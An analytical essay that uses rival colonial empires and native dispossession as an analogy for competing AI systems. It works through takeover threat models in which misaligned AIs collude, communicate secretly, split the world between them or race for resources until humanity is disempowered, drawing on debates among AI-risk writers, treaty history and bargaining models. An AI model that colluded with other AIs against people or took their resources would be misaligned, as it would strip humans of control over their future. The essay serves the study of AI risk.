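# Rival colonial powers and native dispossession as an analogy for competing AIs

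## The hope that rival AIs protect people, and the colonial reply

Proponents of the colonial analogy use it to argue that several very capable AI systems with conflicting goals could fight among themselves and still take control from people. European states fought each other for centuries while taking land and power from native peoples on several continents. The analogy is a reply to the hope, common in writing on AI risk, that such systems would keep one another in check, as great powers sometimes do, and so leave people safe.

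Portugal and Spain began this expansion in the fifteenth century, when the Portuguese seized ports and built forts along the African coast and the Spanish conquered the Canary Islands. In the sixteenth century Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and Portuguese fleets seized ports around the Indian Ocean. England, France and the Netherlands founded colonies in North America and the Caribbean in the seventeenth century. Britain's East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, began ruling territory in India in the eighteenth. Between about 1880 and 1914 European states divided nearly all of Africa. The United States, founded by colonists, kept taking native land through the nineteenth century. Historians call the common result dispossession, the taking of a people's land and political independence by conquest, settlement, treaty or law.

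*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Alexander Koch and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the arrival of Europeans led to about 56 million deaths in the Americas by 1600, roughly nine tenths of the population. Epidemics caused most of these deaths, so the figure is not a count of people killed by colonists. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Justin Farrell and colleagues, 2021) compares the historical and present-day lands of Indigenous nations in the contiguous United States. It finds that the nations have lost 98.9 percent of their land if territory shared by several nations is counted once for each, and 93.9 percent if it is counted only once. These percentages include land lost by any means. Neither study compares places that had one coloniser with places that had several, so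 neither isolates the effect of rivalry.

### Why several AIs might be safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the most careful case for the hope that rival AIs will protect people. Their draft paper discusses what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, will shape the future or several will. A world is multipolar when it has several powerful actors and none can dominate the rest. Suppose, they write, that each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ninety percent chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them are aligned, so people have powerful advocates.

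They see two ways in which this could save people. A critical mass of aligned AIs might be enough, even if most AIs are misaligned. Or people might matter as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The second resembles play-off politics, in which a weaker people gains concessions by threatening to side with one strong power against another.

The thought experiment relies on the law of large numbers, which requires draws that are at least partly independent. AI companies borrow methods from each other, so a flaw in one company's training may well turn up in the others'. If alignment succeeds or fails everywhere together, then "ten percent" means a one-in-ten chance that nearly all the AIs are aligned, and having many of them helps very little. Making the AIs more varied would restore some independence, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this would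 also make them harder to align by the same method.

They call their judgement tentative, and they name a danger of their own. AIs locked in a long war could destroy people as a "civilian casualty", and if such wars are likely enough, people might do better to gamble on a single AI. Their model also gives no assurance that several AIs would survive to check one another. In its simplest form the first powerful AI wins outright whenever

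AT < LT + DT

where AT is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and LT the rival's lag in development. Suppose that the lag runs to months and attacks take days. The illustrative probabilities they assign to that situation put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. The colonial reply does not dispute any of this. Its proponents grant that many AIs survive, and deny that the number of AIs protects anyone.

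In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge compares rogue AIs to criminals. Societies survive criminals and sociopaths because most people cooperate to control them. A rogue AI could be controlled in the same way if there are many other AIs, most of them aligned, and attack is not much easier than defence. Millidge adds that a world of many AIs gives developers more than one attempt, so if the first AI is badly aligned, they can learn from it and do better with its successors.

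The economist Robin Hanson compares living in an age of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and cares mostly that the locals respect property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people, then people could live long and comfortably on their savings. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, quoted this passage in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* and objected that AIs might be able to merge, combining their goals and acting as one agent. Such AIs would not need law among themselves, so working to preserve today's legal institutions would not help people much.

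### The colonial reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, drew on history to answer Hanson in a comment under Dai's post. He reposted it three years later in a discussion headed *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*. He begins with a tiger that cannot understand why a band of hunters attacks it when it has pounced on only one of them. He then describes hunter-gatherers who raid a village and find that its neighbours have sent an army. His last example is the colonised nations, who saw Europeans "so busy fighting each other constantly" and yet able to divide continents between them more or less peacefully. He cites the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion, in which rival powers extracted concessions from China.

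Kokotajlo then imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe, who advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties, form alliances, and rely on the laws and balance of power that keep the peace among Europeans. Kokotajlo writes that the prophet "would have been disastrously wrong", and he expects something similar if there are several AIs. They may compete furiously or even fight, and still leave people out of whatever deal they reach, as European powers often did to their native allies.

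In March 2020 Kokotajlo took the history further in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. It is mainly about how a small force, and by extension a small AI, could conquer a much larger world, but a passage headed "Being disunited" discusses rivalry among the conquerors. The men who conquered Mexico and Peru and seized the Indian Ocean ports were all fighting or defying other Europeans at the time. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited these divisions, allied with some invaders against the rest, and came out on top. His answer is partly that the invaders were more cunning in diplomacy, and mostly that they "presumably were united in the ways that mattered". He does not specify those ways, which we would need to know before applying the lesson to AIs. He says he is not a historian and grants that the cases prove nothing about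 AI.

People might also give rival AIs power themselves. Native rulers who were losing a war sometimes offered a European power a foothold in return for troops, and their enemies then turned to a rival European power to keep up. Similarly, the United States might give possibly misaligned AIs a larger role in its economy or military to gain an edge over China, and China might follow for the same reason, with both putting off the problem of misalignment.

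In the 2022 discussion, one participant, apparently Hanson, accepted that AIs might become powerful but doubted that they would naturally band together against people. Kokotajlo had compared people with horses, which humans dominated because horses coordinate badly. The participant objected that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not begin as the servants of particular horses. Kokotajlo answered by imagining an island, Atlantis, that European explorers reach in 1500. High cliffs make it impossible to invade. Its laws let the inhabitants use European technology but forbid them to understand it, which represents people's inability to keep up with AI research. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, managers and inventors, always on their own terms. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it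 absurd to expect the Atlanteans to stay in charge.

The Atlantis story shows that a gradual start in a servant's role is not a safeguard by itself. But it assumes that the newcomers have no particular wish to serve Atlantis, and whether AIs will wish to serve people is the question of alignment. Kokotajlo accepts this, writing that building the AIs is a huge advantage if people use it to solve alignment or to limit what AIs can do.

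The other point in dispute is whether AIs would coordinate well. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted in February 2023, casts doubt on the usual reasons for thinking they would. An AI may have no explicit list of goals to merge with another's, and one neural network reading another's code may be about as useful as two people exchanging brain scans. Kokotajlo answered that the conquistadors had conquered while fighting each other, and that AIs might not need to coordinate much. The questioner agreed that people could lose control even to AIs that coordinate poorly, and had only wanted to test the claim that AIs would be especially good at coordinating.

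### The argument in premises

With its parts laid out in order, the colonial reply looks like this:

1. Several AIs, or several groups of AIs, become much better than people at gaining and holding power.
2. None of them values people's independence enough to defend it at a serious cost to itself.
3. People control things that these AIs can use, such as land, energy, computing hardware and legal authority.
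4. People can neither defeat the AIs nor catch up with them in time.
5. European powers stood in roughly this relation to many native peoples, and their wars with one another did not prevent dispossession.

Rivalry among the AIs is not enough to prevent disempowerment, which means people permanently losing the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive.

The hope and the colonial reply conflict over premise 2. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that a tenth of the AIs are on humanity's side. If that tenth has real power, premise 2 is false and the argument fails. So the reply does not refute their thought experiment, though it does refute the idea that AIs would protect people merely because the AIs' goals conflict.

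Premise 4 may fit AIs better than it fits Europeans. In setting up the Atlantis story, Kokotajlo remarks that a technologically weaker people could in principle learn the stronger side's methods and catch up. Humans may be unable to do this with AIs that think faster and better than they do.

Premise 5 more easily supports the claim that rivalry sometimes fails to protect people than the claim that it usually fails. One clear case of rival conquerors destroying a people establishes the weaker claim, but the stronger one requires knowing how often rivalry helped, which a list of successful conquests cannot show. Kokotajlo defends his three cases against the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three huge conquests from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be luck, and he sees few failed attempts to set beside them. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that small European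 forces could win, but it leaves open whether native peoples would have fared better or worse against a single united Europe.

People who discuss the analogy often draw two stronger conclusions alongside the modest one, and tend to run them together. The first is that the rivals will agree to exclude the weaker party. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Kokotajlo quotes in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code and so cannot take part in their agreements. The second is that people lose even if the rivals agree on nothing and each pursues its own ends. Kokotajlo's 2019 comment contains both conclusions, since his AIs fight furiously and also strike a deal. His 2023 answer relies only on the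 second.

If developers could reliably stop AIs from communicating in secret, or could train them to betray each other's plots, that would do much to prevent a deal among AIs but almost nothing to stop AIs that didn't need one. The colonial evidence for these two dangers also differs. Partition, the division of a territory among outside powers, usually without its inhabitants' consent, is evidence that rivals can agree at a third party's expense. Conquests that went ahead while the conquerors were feuding suggest that agreement was unnecessary.

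### Three forms of coordination

"Coordination" covers several different things in this debate, and much of the confusion goes away once they have separate names.

**Explicit agreement** is coordination by a negotiated deal, such as a partition treaty. For AIs, the deal could be a merger of the kind Dai describes or a division of spoils. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives an example from AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, in which the leading American AI and its Chinese rival form a coalition and split the world.

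Deals of this kind are harder to reach than they look. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational rivals may fight, even though fighting harms both, when each has private information and reason to misrepresent it, or when neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold between rival AIs. A stronger AI would still gain by attacking a weaker one that had made concessions. They therefore assume AIs will fight rather than bargain, though they allow that large gains from trade might change this.

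If they are right, the claim that AIs will agree to exclude people is much weaker. But the same reasoning also undermines the hope that rival AIs will protect people. An AI that cannot be trusted to keep a bargain with another AI is no safer as a partner for people, whose power to punish a betrayal would be smaller and would shrink every year. In the 2022 discussion, Kokotajlo makes a related point about what happens after an alliance succeeds. Suppose people and all the other AIs unite against one AI and defeat it. The surviving AIs must then choose whom to turn on next, and by then the people are closer to a burden than an asset. An AI that does not have to worry about harming people may even fight better.

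**Shared rules** are norms that rivals accept among themselves without a deal on each case. European governments could respect one another's claims to overseas territory without asking whether its inhabitants had any claim. AIs might similarly leave one another's data centres alone while treating everything people own as open to taking. Hanson's retirement argument depends instead on a single law that covers strong and weak alike. The imagined prophet wrongly assumes that the rules Europeans keep with one another will also cover his tribe. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* offers a mechanism for such exclusion, which is that rival colonisers talk to each other far more easily and often than either talks to the people whose land they want.

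**Parallel action** means that rivals act separately, without a deal, but their actions have the same combined result for a third party as a deal would. Two settler governments that each push their own frontier westward leave the people in between with less land, whatever the governments think of each other. Similarly, several AIs might each buy up electricity, land and computing hardware to stay ahead of the rest. People's share of resources would then fall even though no AI was targeting them. Fearon's obstacles to bargaining wouldn't prevent this, because the AIs wouldn't need to bargain. Mutual distrust may even make each AI buy faster.

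### Three kinds of multipolar world

The analogy does not bear equally on every world with many AIs.

If misaligned AIs coordinate, people effectively face a single opponent, and the hope of checks and balances fails almost by definition. Whether AIs can make and keep deals is unsettled, and is largely a technical question about AIs. Treaties among nineteenth-century governments show that enemies sometimes can, but they don't show whether neural networks can verify each other's promises.

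The analogy fits best when misaligned AIs do not coordinate. Each has its own goals, none of which includes people's welfare, and they distrust or fight one another. A native government would have faced something close to this in Spain, Portugal, France and Britain. The hope that rival AIs will protect people is also most tempting in this case, because the conflict among them is real and visible. Anyone who relies on that hope has to explain why the AIs' hostility to each other would lead them to protect people rather than race to take what people have.

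The third kind of world contains competing AIs that are all aligned, each with its makers or with people at large. Colonial history is a poor guide here, because no empire was created by the people it ruled to serve them. The worry in this world is that the AIs' alignment could erode without any of them setting out to conquer people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes AIs that spend part of their effort helping people and so grow more slowly than AIs that spend everything on growth, until the helpful ones are a small minority or have changed to keep up. Even without such pressure, AIs that constantly learn from each other might drift, and most directions of drift lead away from human values.

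The world that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, with one aligned AI in ten, falls between these cases. Its outcome depends on how much power the aligned AIs hold rather than on how many there are. They mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints that keep a system aligned also make it slightly less capable. Even a small handicap could matter a great deal in a long contest. The colonial counterpart would be a European power that sincerely took a native people's side. Its value as an ally would depend on its strength against the other empires and on how long it had reasons to stay.

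## How rival empires divided native land by agreement

In June 1494 envoys from Castile, the larger part of what became Spain, met envoys from Portugal in the village of Tordesillas to decide who owned lands that hardly any European had seen. The two crowns had made peace only fifteen years earlier and were now quarrelling over the Atlantic, which Columbus had crossed for Castile in 1492. The envoys signed an explicit agreement to divide territory that neither crown held. Rival empires kept making such deals for the next four centuries, often between wars with each other.

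### A line through unseen land

Pope Alexander VI had tried to settle the quarrel in 1493. He granted Castile the newly discovered lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, apart from any that already had a Christian ruler. Portugal protested, and the envoys at Tordesillas moved the line another 270 leagues west, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*.

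Under the *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the new line ran from pole to pole. Portugal took everything to the east of it and Castile everything to the west, including lands not yet found. Each crown agreed not to send ships into the other's half to explore, trade or conquer. If a crew found land on the wrong side, their ruler had to surrender it immediately. Castile's ships could still cross the Portuguese half, since they had no other way to reach their own.

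Much of the text deals with the two crowns' distrust of each other. Within ten months they were to send ships on a joint voyage to measure the line, with equal numbers of pilots, astrologers and sailors from each side. Some of each side's men would sail on the other's ships, so that both would witness the same measurements. Columbus was away on his second voyage and might already have found lands unknown to the envoys, so they set a cut-off date. Any land that Castile's ships found by 20 June in the last 120 leagues before the line would go to Castile, and any land nearer to Cape Verde would go to Portugal. The envoys swore on the cross to keep the agreement, never to ask the pope to release them from the oath, and not to use a release if he offered one.

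The clauses that divide the lands do not mention their inhabitants. Only the words "trade" and "conquest" imply that anyone lived there. The envoys knew nothing about most of these people, so they could hardly have meant them any particular harm. They left the inhabitants out because the dispute was between Castile and Portugal, and only those two had to agree to settle it.

The treaty drew a line down the Atlantic but did not settle where the two halves met on the far side of the globe. According to Cartwright's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the agreement was not fully tested until Spain found its own sea route to Asia across the Pacific. The two crowns needed another treaty in 1529 to settle the Asian side. Other governments had not signed and saw no reason to obey. In 1496, two years after Tordesillas, the king of England commissioned the Cabots to claim lands for him.

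### Why a deal beat a war

Wars destroy things that both sides would rather keep, and this is the starting point for Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose that a territory is worth 100 to each of two empires. Each would win a war over it half the time, and the war would cost each of them 20 whoever won. For each empire, fighting is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30

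Together the empires expect 60 from fighting over a territory worth 100, because the war uses up the other 40. Any split that gives each of them more than 30 is therefore better for both than fighting. If the first empire would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides fractions a and b of the territory's value, both prefer a split to war when the first empire's share is between p − a and p + b. A stronger empire gets more. If it would win four times out of five at the same costs, war is worth 60 to it and nothing to its rival, so it will not settle for less than 60.

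Fearon's example has two parties, but a colonial partition also affects a third, the people who live on the land. Neither empire counts their loss, so whether it is 100 or 10,000, the empires would still prefer dividing the land to fighting over it. The inhabitants affect the empires' calculations only if they can inflict losses on whoever takes the land, for instance by armed resistance. Suppose each empire bears these losses in proportion to the land it takes. If the empires fight each other, the winner either takes all the land and bears all the losses, or leaves the land alone if it is no longer worth having.

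| Cost the inhabitants can impose | Each empire's gain from an even split | Each empire's expected gain from war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | −10 |
| 110 | −5 | −20 |

The last row is the only one in which the land is not worth taking. Resistance below the level in that row makes a deal between the empires easier, because it lowers the value of the land without lowering the cost of a war between them. With a resistance cost of 40, both empires prefer any split between about 17/83 and 83/17 to war. The inhabitants could also ally with one empire against the other, but that would change the empires' shares without necessarily leaving the inhabitants any land.

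Real governments could not look these numbers up, and rivals may fail to find a good bargain even when one exists. If each empire is certain that it would win, each expects war to be worth 80, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. But rivals can make most disputes divisible by adding money or trading one issue for another. Fearon's examples include the United States' purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Native peoples lived in both territories, and neither sale needed their consent.

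### A rule about who came first

A treaty between two colonial powers could not settle claims among five or six. Over time, European governments came to share a rule for deciding in advance whose claim to respect. Its best-known statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1823 decision in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*. The plaintiffs claimed land north of the Ohio River that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had sold in 1773 and 1775. Both sides agreed that these nations had rightfully possessed the land, but Chief Justice John Marshall held that the sales gave the buyers no title that an American court could recognise.

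According to Marshall, the European powers were rivals for the same continent and needed a principle "to avoid conflicting settlements, and consequent war with each other". The principle was that discovery gave title to the government whose subjects had made it, "against all other European governments", and that possession completed the title. Native peoples could go on living on their land, but they lost much of their sovereignty and could sell the land only to the discovering government.

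This restriction hurt native nations even where nobody was fighting, because the European governments had in effect agreed not to bid against each other. With only one lawful buyer, a nation could no longer hold out for the best offer from France, Britain or a private company. It had to accept the one buyer's price or keep the land and hope to defend it.

The rule did not end wars between the colonial powers. England and the Netherlands both accepted it but still fought over New Netherland, because each claimed to have come first. France and Britain spent years disputing the boundaries of Nova Scotia. Their commissioners exchanged what Marshall called "very able and elaborate, though unsuccessful arguments", the two governments took over the dispute, and a long war followed. In the treaty that ended it in 1763, the two powers divided much of the continent along the Mississippi. Britain gave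 up its claim to everything west of the river, where it held no land. After that, in Marshall's account, if Britain had tried to buy land there from its native owners, it would have been invading French territory.

France ceded Louisiana to Spain in a secret treaty at about the same time, and Spain later gave it back. When the United States bought it from France, the territory was still, in Marshall's words, "almost entirely occupied by numerous tribes of Indians". Wars and treaties changed which European government held a claim, but neither reopened the question of whether the inhabitants' ownership counted.

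Marshall's account was not neutral, because his own country's land titles rested on the rule. He upheld it partly for that reason, though he called the underlying claim "extravagant". He also made the rule sound more uniformly accepted than it was. The plaintiffs pointed to land in the eastern states that colonists held under native deeds, and to a Rhode Island charter that described the settlers' purchases from the native inhabitants. Marshall accepted that colonists had sometimes bought land from native owners and kept it, but he attributed this to local circumstances, such as English civil strife that had kept the crown from enforcing its grants.

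### The Berlin rules and the treaties that followed

By the early 1880s France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium were competing for the mouth of the Congo River, and other governments feared that the rush for claims would lead to war. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck hosted a conference in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. Fourteen states attended, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire. The German Federal Foreign Office's archive page *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* records that nobody consulted any African representative.

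The delegates set out their aims in the preamble to the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*. One was to prevent "misunderstanding and disputes" over new occupations on the African coast. Two articles dealt with this:

- **Article 34** required any power that took new land on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories, so that they could put forward claims of their own.
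- **Article 35** obliged the signatories to maintain enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit.

Neither article required a power to notify the Africans who lived on the land or obtain their consent. In Article 6, the powers did promise to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to help suppress slavery, but they made this promise to each other. No African ruler had signed the Act or could invoke it.

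In the terms of Fearon's example, other clauses reduced what a government could win by war. Merchants of every nation could trade on equal terms throughout the Congo basin, so a government that failed to win territory there could still gain part of that territory's value. The signatories also agreed to seek mediation before going to war over the region.

The Berlin conference produced frontiers only for Leopold's Congo, most of which the powers later revised, though popular accounts have European statesmen carving up the map of Africa there. The German Federal Foreign Office still credits Articles 34 and 35 of the conference's Act with a broad principle of effective occupation, under which a coloniser had to show real authority throughout its territory, not just plant a flag. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, argue that the conference largely failed to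 establish rules for claiming territory. The wording supports them, at least on what the powers formally promised, because both articles concern only the coast and the duty to notify other powers applied only to claims made after the Act.

The powers afterwards partitioned most of the continent through bilateral agreements. Britain made agreements with France over West Africa in 1889, with Germany in 1890, and with Portugal over southern Africa in 1891. The Portuguese agreement came a year after Britain sent Portugal an ultimatum to stop its military operations around Lake Malawi, which fits the expectation that the stronger side gets the better share. Paine and his co-authors traced all 107 borders between African colonies. Half of them did not exist in any form until 1891, six years after Berlin, and half underwent a major revision in 1908 or later.

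The powers needed a way to decide between rival claims to the interior, and they settled on treaties with African rulers. Under what they called the principle of suzerainty, a power with a recognised treaty with a ruler could claim everything that ruler governed. British agents signed about one treaty a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and about 59 a year over the next decade.

In 1885 the Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm, obtained a treaty from the caliph of Sokoto, in what is now northern Nigeria. In 1890 France accepted that Britain would have whatever "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto", and the two governments drew a straight line across country they hardly knew. As they learned more, France contested the northern limits of the caliph's domain, and the two governments redrew the border in 1898 and again in 1904. Paine and colleagues find that older political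 frontiers, most of them those of African states, directly shaped 66 of the 107 borders. African rulers therefore influenced where the borders ran, though they seldom had any say in whether Europeans would rule on both sides.

The agreements were fragile too, and lasted only while the parties were strong enough to defend their shares. Britain and France came close to war in 1898, first over Bussa on the Niger and then at Fashoda on the Nile, after years of treaty-making. Germany had hosted the Berlin conference, yet when it lost the First World War, the victors divided its African colonies among themselves.

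### Did the weak lose because nobody talked to them?

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, offers an explanation in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. Ruthenis thinks misaligned AIs would cooperate against people, contrary to some people's hope of controlling them by playing them off against each other. Ruthenis sets aside more exotic reasons, such as AIs inspecting each other's code, and bases the argument on communication. Strong parties can talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to weak ones, or than weak ones talk among themselves. This gives them more chances to protect their interests while a deal is taking shape, and each round of bargaining pushes the outcome further towards what they want.

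Ruthenis illustrates this with a story. Two industrial nations that have long hated each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe sees an opportunity, since the newcomers want resources the tribe knows where to find, and each nation would love to see the other walk into a trap. The tribe's negotiator meets both sides, leaks a little of what each has said, and finally offers one of them an alliance in return for protection.

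The offer is sensible and the nation considers it. But between its meetings with the tribe, the two nations meet many times to discuss borders, trade and matters the tribe has never heard of. The first nation hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another argument. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable. Soon both nations know the tribe's plan, and the rival makes a counter-offer the tribe could not match. The two nations then reach a deal at the tribe's expense, even though each had initially preferred the tribe to the other.

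A commenter on the post objected that rival colonisers mostly fought each other, and that native peoples took sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The commenter didn't claim that they generally did, but said that outcomes varied a great deal. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the choice of ally probably mattered. Tordesillas and the treaty of 1763 show that the same governments could fight each other and also divide land by agreement, so frequent wars don't refute Ruthenis. Whether the weak were excluded because the powers could communicate is a separate question.

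A simpler explanation is that native peoples could not hurt the colonial powers enough to deter partition. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which a people had good channels of communication with the colonial powers but little means of hurting them, or the reverse.

Ethiopia comes close to such a test, because one ruler was in both positions within a few years. The emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy in 1889. The Italian text required him to conduct his foreign affairs through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Italy then announced a protectorate. The chapter *Ethiopia, International Law and the First World War* recounts that Menelik learned of this through his correspondence with European monarchs, chiefly Queen Victoria. He protested to the Italian king and wrote again to the other monarchs. In 1891 he told them that he had "no intention at all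 to remain an indifferent spectator" while distant powers divided Africa. He withdrew from the treaty in 1893 and informed the European governments in proper diplomatic form.

European governments ignored the territorial claims that Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia made in 1891. Italy invaded, and on 1 March 1896 Menelik's army destroyed the Italian force at Adwa. By October Italy had recognised Ethiopia's "absolute and unlimited independence". Britain, France and Italy then negotiated borders with him directly, and he gained large amounts of disputed land. Years of letters had not persuaded these governments, but after Adwa they knew that trying to take his country would bring heavy losses. Menelik also joined in the partition, extending his rule over neighbouring peoples who could not inflict comparable losses on him.

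One case can't settle the matter, and Menelik's letters did help him. Russia's foreign minister rejected Italy's claim partly because Ethiopia's rulers were Christian kings who exchanged embassies with Europe. Diplomacy also affected Menelik's supply of weapons. In the Brussels Act of 1890, the colonial powers had agreed to restrict firearms imports into much of Africa, which made it harder for Africans to resist any of them. In an 1895 note published by the U.S. State Department, Italy accused Menelik of violating the act and claimed to be responsible for Ethiopia's compliance. Britain's 1897 treaty with him, now in the online archive of the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, allowed arms for him to cross British-controlled territory under the act's conditions.

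In North America, by contrast, native nations won a concession without taking part in the negotiations. None of them signed the treaty of 1763, yet in the same year the British crown forbade its subjects to buy or settle land west of the rivers that flow to the Atlantic. Marshall's explanation was that the native nations were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded as formidable enemies", and that the crown needed to calm their fears for their property. The ban did not last, and in 1779 Virginia opened a land office to sell what is now Kentucky.

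Native rulers could also win some concessions through communication, without threatening force. In 1922 a new border between Belgian and British territory cut off Gisaka, a region that had belonged to the kingdom of Rwanda. The Rwandan king, the Belgians and the Catholic Church campaigned together for its return, and Belgium and Britain moved the border to the Kagera River. Rwanda regained the land but stayed under Belgian rule. British agents signed hundreds of treaties with African rulers during the partition, and most of those rulers could likewise influence only the details, at best.

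The cost of conquest therefore seems to explain whether the powers left a people out of an agreement better than communication does, while communication explains more about the terms. The two overlap, because native peoples who could not easily coordinate with each other could not combine to make conquest expensive. Frequent contact also does not reliably produce a deal between strong powers. The French and British commissioners had ample opportunity to talk, and their governments still went to war. Rivals with reason to bluff about their strength, as in Fearon's account, can talk at length without coming closer to agreement.

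### What rival AIs would have to manage

To repeat Tordesillas, AIs would have to find a division that each prefers to fighting, and then keep to it. The second may be harder. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down. Suppose that two AIs are evenly matched today, as in the first example, but next year one would have a 90% chance of winning a war. War would then be worth 70 to that AI, so it could reopen the deal and leave its rival with at most 30. Fighting now is also worth 30 to the rival, so the rival has little reason to wait unless the rising AI can guarantee it a better share later.

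The European powers had partial remedies, such as joint surveys, notification, free trade and compensation elsewhere, but their bargains still often failed. Experiments have only begun to test how well AIs bargain with each other. If people can make the losses from a takeover exceed the gains, the AIs have nothing to divide. If people cannot, partition still requires AIs that can make and keep bargains that exclude people.

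## How rivalry without agreement sped up conquest

European powers made one another more dangerous to native peoples through parallel action, without needing an agreement. Fighting each other gave them better weapons and more practice using them. Fear that a rival would arrive first led them to seize land they might otherwise have left alone.

### War as a tournament

By the eighteenth century Europeans led the world in gunpowder weapons. This is odd, because the Chinese invented gunpowder and armies across Asia and the Middle East used it expertly. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), offers an explanation that he later expanded into a book. A good deal depends on it. In History News Network's interview *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he puts the share of the globe that Europeans conquered between 1492 and 1914 at 84 percent.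 Europe itself has only about 8 percent of the planet's land, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*

War alone cannot explain why Europeans became so much better at fighting, though historians often credit Europe's constant wars. Premodern societies nearly everywhere fought wars, as the historian Walter Scheidel (2017) points out in a review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* Hoffman attributes the Europeans' advantage to the kind of war their rulers fought, a tournament in which the winner took a valuable prize and the loser got nothing.

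Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which might be territory, a trade monopoly or glory. The first ruler puts in z1 units of military effort, at a cost of c1 per unit, and the second puts in z2 units at c2. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler expects to gain

P × z1/(z1 + z2) − c1 × z1

He keeps adding effort until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs him. The second ruler does the same, which gives two conditions:

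P × z2/(z1 + z2)² = c1

P × z1/(z1 + z2)² = c2

Adding them together and rearranging gives the total effort:

z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2)

If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs either ruler 1, each ruler spends 25, wins half the time, and expects to come out 25 ahead. Together they spend 50 on the war, which is half the value of the prize.

Suppose two rulers compete for territory worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending. If each spent 1, each would win half the time and come out 49 ahead on average. But if one spends 1, the other can spend 9, win nine times out of ten, and come out 81 ahead on average. Without a way to enforce restraint, each ends up spending 25 and coming out only 25 ahead.

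Rulers also had to pay for a tax system, a navy and a standing army before they could fight. Suppose this fixed cost is 10 for each ruler. The outcome then depends heavily on how evenly matched the rulers are and how cheaply they can raise men and money.

| Cost per unit of effort | Expected gain before the fixed cost | Do both rulers fight? | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | Yes | 50 |
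| 1 and 3 | 56 and 6 | No, the weaker ruler stays out | Almost none |
| 4 and 4 | 25 and 25 | Yes | 12.5 |

Western Europe resembled the top row, with several rulers of similar strength who could tax heavily and kept the glory while their subjects paid. China was closer to the middle row, because its emperors seldom faced an equal nearby. Hoffman's account of eighteenth-century India fits the bottom row, because rulers there fought often but found it hard to raise revenue.

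Rulers learned by fighting, so each unit of military effort was another chance to stumble on a better gun, ship or drill. If each unit has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough, 50 units have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one, while 12.5 units have only a 12 percent chance. The losers copied whatever had worked, so the next war began with better weapons and methods. Hoffman adds that for this to happen, rulers had to fight with gunpowder rather than older weapons. Early guns were of limited use against the mounted nomads whom Chinese emperors fought in many of their wars.

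Hoffman cites how often these rulers fought and how much their armies improved. France and England were at war with foreign enemies in more than half the years between 1500 and 1799, and Spain in about four fifths of them. In the French army, successful shots per minute for each infantryman rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750, or roughly 1.5 percent a year, which was very fast for a pre-industrial economy. Flintlocks and paper cartridges sped up loading, and the bayonet let commanders replace pikemen with men who carried guns.

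Native peoples do not appear in these equations. A king who armed only against his neighbours could still end up with ships and guns that he or a trading company could use on other continents. Gunpowder weapons were especially useful there because a small garrison with cannon could hold a fort far from home.

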